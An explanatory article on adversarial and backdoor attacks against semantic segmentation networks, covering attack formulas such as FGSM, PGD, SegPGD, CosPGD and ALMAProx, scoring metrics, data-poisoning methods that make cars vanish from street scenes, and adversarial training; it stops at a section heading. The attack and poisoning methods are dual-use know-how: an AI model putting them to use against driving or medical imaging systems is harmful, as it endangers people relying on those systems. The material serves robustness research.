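# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on semantic segmentation models

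## How segmentation models are attacked and how success is scored

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a class label to every pixel of an image. The classes might be road, pedestrian and sky in a photograph from a car, and kidney and tumour in a medical scan. Driving systems and medical imaging tools rely on neural networks for this task, so a labelling error can directly affect a steering decision or a diagnosis. Researchers showed in 2017 that small, deliberately computed changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can severely corrupt the output of these networks. In 2021, researchers showed that tampered training images can plant a hidden fault, called a backdoor, in the network.

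### From image to label map

A segmentation network takes an image of height H and width W, with three colour values at each pixel, and outputs H × W × K numbers, where K is the number of classes. Each number is the probability that one pixel belongs to one class. The label map assigns each pixel its most probable class. The Cityscapes dataset uses 19 classes and contains street photographs of 2048 by 1024 pixels, so one full-size image yields about 2.1 million labels, chosen from about 40 million probabilities.

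Labeling each pixel with its highest-scoring class helps an attacker. If a pixel scores 48% for car and 45% for road, it is labeled car, and a shift of a few percentage points changes the label to road. The label map doesn't show how close the two scores were.

Most current designs descend from fully convolutional networks (FCNs), which replaced the last layers of an image classifier with convolutions so that the output keeps the image's spatial layout. In early FCNs each output pixel drew on a fairly small neighbourhood, and much of the later work went into widening it:

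- U-Net, a favourite in medical imaging, shrinks the image to gather context and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry fine detail across.
- PSPNet pools features over regions of several sizes.
- DeepLab spreads its filters out by leaving gaps between the weights, so that a 3 × 3 filter with a spacing of three covers a 7 × 7 area with only nine weights. It runs several spacings side by side.
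- Transformers such as SegFormer and Swin cut the image into patches and use attention to relate the patches to one another.

Unlike semantic segmentation models, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines an object without naming its class. The user indicates the object with a prompt, such as a point or a box.

Several datasets recur in the attack literature. Cityscapes contains 5,000 finely labelled street scenes from 50 cities, with 2,975 for training and 500 for validation. BDD100K is more varied, with 100,000 driving images taken in different weather and at different times of day, 10,000 of which have segmentation labels. CamVid is an older and much smaller set of labelled frames from driving videos. KiTS-19 contains CT scans of patients with kidney tumours, with the kidney and the tumour marked. Many studies also use Pascal VOC 2012, a set of internet photographs with 20 object classes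 and a background class.

### Why a segmentation network is a different target from a classifier

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the image's one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the attacker has to change thousands or millions of labels with a single altered image. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes the difference in terms of optimisation. Finding the smallest change that fools a classifier involves one constraint, but attacking a full-size Cityscapes image involves one for every pixel, more than two million in all. Some standard classifier attacks don't work with this many constraints because they tune a single penalty weight.

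Attacking a segmentation model also takes more memory and time than attacking a classifier. Attacks usually need the gradient, which gives the direction to change each input value to increase the network's error. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of graphics memory to compute gradients for a single Cityscapes image on one large FCN. Recent attacks on classifiers take up to a few seconds per image, while the same kind of attack on a larger segmentation model takes tens or hundreds of seconds.

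The outputs are also linked, because one input pixel affects the labels of many others, some of them far away, and an attacker can use this. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tried to get moving objects such as cars labelled as part of the background. They perturbed only static parts of Cityscapes scenes, at least a set distance from any moving object, in images shrunk to 1024 by 512 pixels. With a gap of 100 pixels, the attack gave 60% of the targeted pixels the chosen label on PSPNet and 0% on an FCN. With no gap, the figures were 90% and 64%, though PSPNet's was capped because the attack stopped once it reached 90%.

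Sensitivity to such attacks seems to depend on how far across the image a network draws information, which often but not always goes along with accuracy. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive, but their results fit this explanation better. A network with dilated (gapped) convolutions scored slightly below the FCN on clean images, 0.64 against 0.66 mean IoU (an overlap score defined below), yet at a gap of 50 pixels it lost 22% of the targeted pixels, compared with 2% for the FCN.

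Context can also hinder an attacker. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation networks are harder to backdoor than classifiers partly because they draw on the whole image, which dilutes the effect of a small local trigger (the pattern that activates a backdoor). Networks also learn which classes occur together, such as cars and roads, and a training image that relabels every car as something else contradicts this pattern. The two findings are compatible. Nakka and Salzmann had the trained network's gradients and could compute a perturbation to exploit links the network had already learned, whereas a backdoor attacker has to make the network learn a new link, which the rest of the training set often contradicts.

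### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker wants

A test-time attacker alters the input image without changing the trained network. In one common version of the problem, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network's output on the image x + r wrong, or equal to a chosen target. In the other, the attacker does as much damage as possible within a fixed budget, epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Some papers give epsilon on the 0 to 255 scale and others as a fraction, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested budgets from 0.25 to 32, stopping at 32 because the noise had become conspicuous. Even a budget of 0.25 caused errors in every model they tried.

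Only a white-box attacker, who has the network's parameters and can compute exact gradients, can compute such a perturbation directly. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives for black-box attackers, who have neither. A query attack runs the victim network repeatedly on slightly different inputs and estimates the gradient from the changes in its outputs. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a stand-in model and applies it to the victim network, where it may or may not work. Query attacks are the weaker option in practice because a deployed system may limit the number of queries.

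A training-time attacker must control part of the training data but needs no gradients from the victim network, which has not been trained yet. The poisoning rate is the number of altered images divided by the total number of training images. At a rate of 10%, an attacker targeting Cityscapes must insert about 300 altered images. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, make the usual assumptions that the attacker can change the training set but has no access to the network's structure or training loss. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, assume the attacker is a third-party data supplier. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attacker who posts doctored images and annotations online and waits for a developer to use them.

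To poison a segmentation model, an attacker changes part of an image's label map, for example by marking every car pixel as road, and usually adds the trigger to the photograph. Poisoning a classifier involves changing only one label per image. The segmentation attack works only if nobody checks the annotations closely, because anyone who compared the altered map with the photograph would see that the cars were mislabeled. A low poisoning rate makes that comparison less likely. Once the model is in use, the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera.

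A "black-box" attacker can still know a good deal. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the attacker cannot see the victim network but knows its task and the architectures commonly used for it, and has a separate collection of similar images. That is enough to train a stand-in network and tune the trigger on it.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. Rony and colleagues point out that the resulting label maps can look so unrealistic that a system could easily filter them out. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a particular label map, ideally a believable one. For Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues chose a map that was background everywhere, as if the photograph held no objects. Cityscapes has no background class, so they took the most common label at each pixel position across the training set and smoothed the result into a generic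 street scene.

The third goal is to relabel one class and leave the rest unchanged. The true class of the attacked pixels is the victim class, and the label the attacker wants for them is the target class. Car to road is the standard pairing in street scenes because it makes vehicles disappear. Most backdoors have this goal, though Li and colleagues also planted one that makes the model output the same street-scene label map for every triggered image. Zhang and colleagues sort the pairings by whether each class is a countable object, like a car, or an unbounded surface, like road or sky. Changing road to car, for example, adds vehicles that are not there.

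SAM assigns no classes, so this scheme does not apply to it. For SAM, the same team defined success as the trigger distorting the outline, erasing it or adding a false one.

### Scoring an attack

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the correct label. It is easy to read, but large classes dominate it.

Intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes and the main accuracy measure in street-scene work. The Dice score, more common in medical imaging, is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. For a single region, the two scores carry the same information, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial.

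A successful attack lowers those accuracy measures and raises the attack success rate (ASR). Lan and colleagues define ASR as the share of victim-class pixels that the network labels as the target class when the trigger is present. They pair it with two measures of side effects. Clean benign accuracy (CBA) is the backdoored network's mIoU on ordinary images. Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) is its mIoU on triggered images, excluding the victim pixels.

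These numbers can differ widely. For example, a 100-pixel image has 60 pixels of road, 20 of car and 20 of sidewalk. The network labels every pixel correctly until an attack makes it label 18 of the car pixels as road.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, car to road | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Pixel accuracy | 82 / 100 | 82% |
| Car IoU | 2 / 20 | 10% |
| Car Dice | (2 × 2) / (20 + 2) | 18.2% |
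| Road IoU | 60 / 78 | 76.9% |
| Sidewalk IoU | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| mIoU | (10 + 76.9 + 100) / 3 | 62.3% |

Almost all of the car is missing from the prediction, but pixel accuracy is still 82%. Road IoU drops because 18 car pixels are now labeled as road, even though every true road pixel is still correct. If this were a backdoor attack, PBA would be 100% because it excludes the car pixels and every other pixel is correct. CBA would also be 100% because the network made no mistakes before the attack.

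Suppose the same 18 pixels had become sidewalk instead. Pixel accuracy and car IoU would not change. ASR for car to road would be zero, but mIoU would fall further, to 54.2%, because 18 wrong pixels lower the IoU of a 20-pixel sidewalk more than that of a 60-pixel road. Rony and colleagues object to mIoU for a similar reason, that it is biased towards small regions. They measure the share of all labelled pixels that end up wrong, and call an untargeted attack successful only if that share reaches 99%. The car-to-road attack in the table would score 18% and count as a failure.

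Networks also differ in their mIoU on clean images, so Arnab and colleagues report the IoU ratio, which is IoU on attacked images divided by IoU on clean ones. A network that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both get a ratio of 50%, although the first is still more accurate.

A backdoored network's PBA is best compared with the PBA of a clean network on the same images, because PBA can be lower than CBA even without a backdoor. In tests by Lan and colleagues on Cityscapes, a DeepLabV3 network with no backdoor had a CBA of 73.56% and a PBA of 71.43%. This gap of about two points isn't evidence of damage, since it comes largely from leaving the car class out of the average.

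ASR has the least settled definition of these metrics, which is one reason scores from different studies are hard to compare. The nearest equivalent in image classification, the fooling rate in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), counts whole images whose label changes. Segmentation papers mostly count pixels, and the choice of pixels depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues use all pixels of the victim class for most of their attacks, only the chosen object's pixels when the attack targets a single object, and only the region where a false object should appear when the attack tries to create one. Nakka and Salzmann selected the pixels to attack using the network's predictions on the clean image rather than the true labels.

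An ASR also means little without the score of an unattacked network on the same test. For the car-to-road attack, Lan and colleagues measured a negligible 0.13% on their clean DeepLabV3. When Li and colleagues made "wall" the target for every pixel, a clean DeepLabV3 scored 14.8%, presumably because some of those pixels were wall.

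## Perturbations computed for a single image

The simplest test-time attacks are white-box attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. The basic procedure comes from image classification. On a segmentation network, much of the optimization goes toward pixels that are already misclassified, so most later methods change each pixel's weight in the loss.

### The basic attack

The attacker first needs a loss, a single number that rises as the network's output gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is also the usual training loss. For one pixel it is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the pixel's true class. The loss is 0.1 when p is 90%, 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. For an image x of H × W pixels with true label map y, the attack uses the average over pixels:

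L(x, y) = −(1 / HW) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

One round of the attack then goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and compute L.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the image. This gives one number for every colour value, and a positive number means that raising the value would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the signs of these numbers. Move every colour value by a fixed step α, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative.
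4. Clip the result, pulling back any value that lies more than ε from the original or outside the valid colour range.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once, with a step as large as the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

PGD usually starts from the image plus random noise within the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label map and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

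Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran both attacks on PSPNet with a budget of 8/255. On Pascal VOC, FGSM cut mIoU from 76.64% to 36.76%, while PGD cut it to 5.21% in ten steps and 3.37% in a hundred. On Cityscapes, FGSM cut mIoU from 73.98% to 43.76%, while PGD cut it to 0.96% in ten steps and 0.27% in a hundred.

Plain PGD is therefore enough to defeat an ordinary network at this budget. A better attack helps when the budget is much smaller, when the attacker can run only a few steps, or when the network's training included adversarial images. In the last case, a weak attack also makes the defence look better than it is.

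### Pixels that are already wrong

In an attack on a classifier, a higher loss generally means that the image is closer to being mislabeled. In segmentation, the average loss can keep rising without any more pixels changing label. For example, if a pixel is already misclassified, lowering the probability of its correct class from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to its cross-entropy loss but doesn't help the attacker.

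Most of the attack's effort also goes into these useless gains. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) bounds how strongly one pixel influences the attack. With K classes, the squared length of the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the network's class scores lies between K/(K−1) · (1−p)² and (1−p) + (1−p)². For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, that is between 0.01 and 0.11 for a correct pixel with p at 90%, and between 1.03 and 1.97 for a wrong pixel with p at 1%, so the pixel that the attacker has yet to flip has much less influence. Gu and colleagues split the loss into the parts from correct and wrong pixels and found that the wrong pixels dominated the total during the attack.

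The gradient of the loss with respect to one colour value is a sum over all the output pixels that value affects, and the terms can have different signs. Suppose raising one red value would add 3 units to the loss of a pixel that is already wrong, but subtract 1 unit from the loss of each of two pixels that are still correct. The sum is +1, so the attack raises the red value and makes both correct pixels harder to flip.

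The older Dense Adversary Generation attack ignores pixels that are already misclassified. Gu and colleagues found that this works poorly inside PGD. After a few steps, some of the ignored pixels return to their true labels, because nothing in the loss keeps them misclassified.

### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD, the method of Gu and colleagues, is a compromise. It splits the pixels at every step into those that are currently correct and those that are currently wrong, and weights the two groups differently:

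L = (1 − λ)/HW · Σ(correct pixels) −log pᵢ + λ/HW · Σ(wrong pixels) −log pᵢ

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0 and only correctly classified pixels count. About halfway through, a correct pixel counts three times as much as a wrong one. By the end the weights are almost equal, which keeps pixels that were fooled early from becoming correct again. Two curved schedules with the same endpoints worked about as well as this linear one. Counting only correct pixels also strengthens single-step FGSM, which lowered PSPNet on VOC to 30.80% with this change and 36.76% without it.

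Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to SegPGD's hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. At SegPGD's first step, a pixel that scores 48% for its true class and 45% for a rival gets full weight. If the two scores swap, it gets none, although the network's output has hardly changed. Pixels near the decision boundary can switch groups from one step to the next, which makes the direction of the attack fluctuate. The reweighting also weakens as λ rises, so it has the least effect in the attack's final steps.

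CosPGD replaces the split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the pixel's predicted class probabilities P and its true label. The true label is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the weight reduces to a simple ratio:

L = Σᵢ cᵢ · (−log pᵢ), with cᵢ = pᵢ / ‖Pᵢ‖

In the 48-to-45 example, with the remaining 7% on a third class, the weight is 0.73 before the swap and 0.68 after it. For a targeted attack the weight is 1 − c, so pixels whose predictions are furthest from the target count most.

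Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on VOC with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 0.01. The table gives the mIoU after each attack, in per cent.

| Network | Clean mIoU | Attack | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 76.78 | PGD | 13.79 | 5.44 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet | 76.78 | SegPGD | 9.19 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet | 76.78 | CosPGD | 7.03 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |
| DeepLabV3 | 76.17 | PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 7.01 |
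| DeepLabV3 | 76.17 | SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabV3 | 76.17 | CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD is no more effective after 100 steps than after ten, as one would expect if already misclassified pixels dominated the gradient. In example images, 40 steps of PGD or SegPGD made the model label most of the picture as one class that was actually present, so the region that truly belonged to that class stayed correct. CosPGD caused the model to misclassify that region too. Its extra computation is negligible. A 40-step run over VOC with a U-Net took 165 minutes with CosPGD and 163 with SegPGD.

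The size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain. Gu and colleagues also ran 100 steps of PGD on DeepLabV3 with the same dataset, budget and step size, but got 2.85%, while Agnihotri and colleagues got 7.01%. That difference is nearly as large as SegPGD's lead over PGD in the table.

Agnihotri and colleagues' own results do not support their claim that CosPGD, unlike SegPGD, identifies DeepLabV3 as the more robust of the two networks even after very few steps. After three steps of CosPGD, PSPNet is ahead by 7.03% to 4.44%. DeepLabV3 moves ahead by the tenth step with CosPGD and by the fifth with SegPGD. CosPGD is also not always the stronger attack. On one adversarially trained network, SegPGD was slightly stronger after 300 steps at three of the four budgets tested.

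Their results on SegFormer are a better guide to how the attacks perform under a tighter perturbation limit. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, ten steps at 2/255 reduced mIoU to 5.36% with PGD, 3.69% with SegPGD and 2.18% with CosPGD. At 8/255, CosPGD reached 0.00% in ten steps, while the other two were still above zero after a hundred.

TsallisPGD, from May 2026, makes the weighting adjustable. Matyasko and colleagues replace the cross-entropy of each pixel with a more general loss that has one parameter, q:

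L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes the cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 0 it is 1 − p. For any q below 1 the loss has an upper limit, which caps how much a badly misclassified pixel can contribute. Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), which is the cross-entropy gradient, −1/p, multiplied by a pixel weight of p^(1−q). With q = −2 the weight is p³, which is 0.42 for a pixel with p = 0.75 and one millionth for a pixel with p = 0.01.

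The weight grows with p, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so their product peaks in between. Matyasko and colleagues use the lower bound on the gradient to estimate that the peak is at p = (1−q)/(2−q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0, and 0 for q = 1. No fixed q was best for every network and budget, so the attack increases q linearly from −2 to 1. The researchers chose these endpoints from six candidates using held-out images, then kept them fixed.

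Each attack ran for 300 steps with an automatic step size. On Cityscapes, with a perturbation budget of only 0.25/255, PGD cut the mIoU of a normally trained PSPNet from 68.6% to 12.9%, SegPGD to 9.2%, CosPGD to 5.8% and TsallisPGD to 5.6%. On VOC, at the same budget, the attacks cut mIoU from 85.9% to 22.1%, 14.4%, 13.9% and 12.9% respectively. TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, but 15 of those involved adversarially trained networks.

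*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) uses a much cruder rule than TsallisPGD, a masked cross-entropy that ignores every pixel the model already misclassifies. When Matyasko and colleagues tested it on normally trained networks, it beat SegPGD in all six tests and reduced mIoU on Cityscapes to 5.0% at 0.25/255, lower than TsallisPGD did. Gu and colleagues had rejected the same weighting, and the most likely explanation for the difference is the optimiser. A pixel that returns to its true label also returns to the masked loss, and an attack with hundreds of steps that shrink whenever progress stalls has time to flip it again. The weighting may have looked worse than it was partly because it was tested in short runs with a fixed step size.

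EroSeg, from January 2026, selects pixels by confidence. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, observed that attacking only the correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. Their attack therefore begins with correct pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold of 0.8, and raises the threshold at each step:

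τₜ = 1 − (1 − τ₀) · e^(−βt), with τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8

The loss at each step is the cross-entropy over the selected pixels only, with a weight of 0.7 for object pixels and 0.3 for background. Song and colleagues describe the perturbation as spreading from vulnerable pixels to their stable neighbours, like erosion. But the selection rule does not depend on position, so the perturbation spreads outwards only to the extent that confidence is lowest along the edges of objects, which they say is typical. The threshold rises from 0.91 after one step to above 0.996 after five, so from then on only the most certain pixels are left out.

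The table compares the weighting rules on a few example pixels. Each pixel's remaining probability goes to one rival class, so the pixel is correct when p is above 0.5. The first row shows the relative pull of plain cross-entropy, and the others show the factor by which each method multiplies the pixel's loss (or, for TsallisPGD, its gradient) at the start of the attack. The table omits EroSeg's object and background weights.

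| | p = 0.99 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.52 | p = 0.48 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of plain cross-entropy (1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CosPGD | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| TsallisPGD | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.000001 |
| EroSeg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

TsallisPGD and EroSeg both start from pixels that are correct but not certain, although TsallisPGD is described as starting from confident pixels and EroSeg from unconfident ones. TsallisPGD's peak is at 75%, and EroSeg's first threshold is 80%. TsallisPGD then moves to pixels with lower p, including wrong ones, while EroSeg adds pixels that are more certain.

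The evidence for EroSeg as an attack is weaker than for the other methods. On VOC with a budget of 8/255, Song and colleagues report that it brought mIoU below 3% in ten steps, from clean scores of 76.23% on DeepLabV3 and 72.84% on PSPNet, and that it beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD throughout. But Agnihotri and colleagues had already reported 0.69% and 0.41% for CosPGD on the same architectures, with the same budget and number of steps. The step size may partly explain the mismatch. Song and colleagues list α as 0.001, and if that is the step size, ten steps can move a colour value by only a third of the budget. EroSeg's extra weight on objects also suits mIoU, because 20 of the 21 VOC classes are objects and background makes up less than 5% of the score however much of the picture it fills.

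### The smallest perturbation that works

All of these methods work within a fixed budget. ALMAProx, the attack that Rony and colleagues introduced, looks instead for the smallest perturbation δ that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to: the predicted label of pixel i ≠ yᵢ, for every pixel i

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, which ε limits in PGD. Because a few hard-to-attack pixels could ruin the result, the attack aims to succeed on 99% of the labelled pixels. It includes all of them at first and gradually drops the hardest 1%.

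Each pixel has its own penalty, which depends on how far the score of the true class is ahead of the highest-scoring other class. Each penalty has its own multiplier, which the attack adjusts after every step according to whether the pixel is misclassified yet. This is another way of reweighting pixels, but the weights come from the optimisation instead of a formula fixed in advance.

Each step first changes δ in the direction that lowers the penalties. It then shrinks δ by capping every colour change at a value β, chosen to minimise ½‖δ′ − δ‖² + λβ, where δ′ is the capped perturbation and λ here is the step size. A lower cap makes the perturbation smaller, and the squared term keeps the cap from undoing too much of the first change. A simple search finds the best β in at most 29 rounds. With 500 steps per image, attacking the largest network on the Cityscapes validation set took about 24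 hours.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMAProx with a version of PGD that searches for the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack succeeds in 40 steps. The table gives the median perturbation size on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images.

| Dataset and network | Clean mIoU (%) | PGD, untargeted | ALMAProx, untargeted | PGD, targeted | ALMAProx, targeted |
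|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DeepLabV3+ | 77.4 | 80.10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| VOC, FCN | 76.4 | 152.08 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | 80.1 | 255 | 0.24 | 3.49 | 1.15 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer | 81.8 | 255 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 0.65 |

Pixel accuracy on these networks was between 94.7% and 96.7% before the attack, and a successful attack reduces it to at most 1%. The untargeted PGD results are compatible with the earlier ones, where PGD at 8/255 left a few per cent of mIoU, even though they seem to conflict. PGD easily causes most pixels to be misclassified but stalls on the last few per cent, so it misses the 99% target.

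PGD does far better when the attack is targeted, which is consistent with the explanation of why untargeted PGD stalls. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy towards the desired labels, so a pixel that has reached its target has almost no loss left and contributes little to the gradient. The pixels that have not reached their targets therefore dominate it. Rony and colleagues attribute the ease of targeted attacks on VOC to the choice of target, since background is the most frequent class there. That cannot fully explain the improvement, because PGD also does much better on Cityscapes, where the target is a full street scene.

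Most of ALMAProx's untargeted perturbations are too small to be preserved in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding removes any change below 0.5, and three of the four untargeted medians are below that. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, like the others they tested, does not produce valid 8-bit images. Their results measure how small a perturbation can fool the network when its input is not rounded. The tests of TsallisPGD at 0.25/255 have the same limitation.

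The headline figure is the smallest perturbation for one attack and the lowest mIoU for the other, so the two can't be compared directly. Croce and colleagues compared the attacks by counting the images on which each failed to make 99% of pixels wrong within a given perturbation budget. On a normally trained network, 500 steps of ALMAProx did about as well as 300 steps with the masked loss, and an ensemble of several attacks did slightly better at most budgets.

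Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, clipped ALMAProx's perturbations to a fixed limit. They ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. With a limit of 8/255, the attacks reduced the pixel accuracy of normally trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 networks from between 91.8% and 93.1% to 0.00% on both VOC and Cityscapes. Their mIoU also fell to 0.00%.

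### The 2017 findings on model choice

Early results were more encouraging. In 2017, Arnab and colleagues tested eight architectures with FGSM and iterated versions of it, and found large differences in robustness. Networks built on ResNet, whose residual connections let signals skip layers, held up better than those built on the older VGG design. Size made little difference, and E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean VOC images, but a multiscale version of DeepLab v2 was the most robust, and Arnab and colleagues suggested preferring robust models of this kind for safety-critical uses.

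The multiscale DeepLab processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and takes the most confident prediction at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues attributed its robustness to convolutional networks responding differently when an image changes size, so that a perturbation computed at one scale loses its effect at another. In one iterated attack on VOC with a budget of 8, a perturbation computed at half size had no effect on the full-size network. Much of this protection disappears when the attacker computes the perturbation on the multiscale network itself, but some remains. Under FGSM, the multiscale network then kept an IoU ratio of 53.1%, against 37.3% to 39.7% for the single-scale versions when attacked directly. Under the iterated attack, it kept 21.5%, against 15.5% to 18.0%.

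They saw the same pattern with simple transformations of the input. JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and greyscale conversion, each with random settings, all seemed to protect the multiscale network from the iterated attack. When the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the transformation before each step, JPEG compression and blurring still helped marginally, but colour jitter and greyscale conversion no longer helped.

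Later attacks overturned much of the remaining evidence of robustness. Rony and colleagues point out that the networks in Arnab and colleagues' 2017 study kept an mIoU of around 50% at a budget of 1/255, whereas ALMAProx reduced DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes to 2.1% with perturbations no larger than 0.55/255. The networks were different, but ALMAProx also ran for 500 steps. Arnab and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounded up, with ε in units of 1/255, which gives two steps at a budget of 1/255.

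Too few steps may also explain their puzzling result that FGSM beat the iterated attack on Cityscapes at large budgets, but their iterated attack also differed from PGD by pushing each pixel towards its least likely class. With ordinary PGD and a budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues found the reverse. Ten steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 0.96%, while FGSM reduced it only to 43.76%.

The tests of SegPGD, CosPGD, ALMAProx and TsallisPGD did not include DeepLab v2, so they neither confirm nor overturn its place at the top of the ranking. The ranking matters less now because ALMAProx can fool even the most resistant of the ordinary networks it was tested on with changes of about half a brightness level. Those networks still differ, with median untargeted perturbations from 0.24 to 0.51 on the 0 to 255 scale.

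## What happens to models trained to resist attack

The main defence against these attacks is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has just perturbed. The first segmentation networks trained this way seemed to keep an mIoU of about 30% under attack, with little loss of performance on clean images. Most of that robustness disappeared when other researchers attacked the same networks for longer and with a wider set of methods.

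### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and f_θ(x + δ) is its output on the perturbed image. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Each round goes as follows.

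1. Take a batch of training images and run a short attack on them, usually three to seven steps of PGD, against the network in its current state.
2. Replace some or all of the images with their perturbed versions, but keep the correct label maps.
3. Compute the usual training loss and update the weights.

Adversarial training needs a new attack for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein estimate that training with a k-step inner attack takes k + 1 times as much computation as normal training. The inner attack is therefore short, although a proper test of the finished network may take hundreds of steps.

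Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Early methods perturbed only half of each batch to limit this drop.

### DDC-AT and SegPGD training

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) published the first thorough study, *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. Their baseline perturbed half of each batch, using three attack steps and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). On Cityscapes it lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU from 74.6% to 69.0%. They designed their main method, DDC-AT, to recover some of that loss.

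DDC-AT adds two temporary branches to the network. Clean pixels whose predicted label changes under attack go to one of them, an auxiliary branch. The main branch gets the other clean pixels and every pixel of the perturbed images. The second temporary branch learns to predict this division. The division is meant to keep the main branch from having to fit fragile clean pixels together with their perturbed versions while the network still represents the two very differently. Fewer pixels change label as training goes on, so nearly all pixels end up in the main branch, and the finished network keeps only that branch.

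Under a six-step attack, the DDC-AT version of PSPNet had an mIoU of 33.8% on VOC, compared with 27.9% for the baseline and 5.4% for an undefended network. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28.7%, 25.8% and 2.1%. The DDC-AT model's clean mIoU was 76.0% on VOC and 71.7% on Cityscapes, within three points of normal training. Xu and colleagues considered the six-step VOC results close to the worst case because using 10 or 20 steps changed the average by no more than 2.5 points.

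Gu and colleagues got a different result when they ran PGD on the released VOC network. Its mIoU was 28.46% after 10 steps, 19.03% after 20 and 10.51% after 100.

The SegPGD paper's own training method also perturbed half of each batch, but used SegPGD as the inner attack. On Cityscapes, with three inner steps, it raised PSPNet's mIoU under 100 steps of PGD from 3.95% with PGD training to 13.04%. With seven inner steps, the two methods were nearly equal, at 23.13% for SegPGD training and 22.8% for PGD training. In this test, lengthening the inner attack helped much more than SegPGD's reweighting did.

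### Testing the same networks harder

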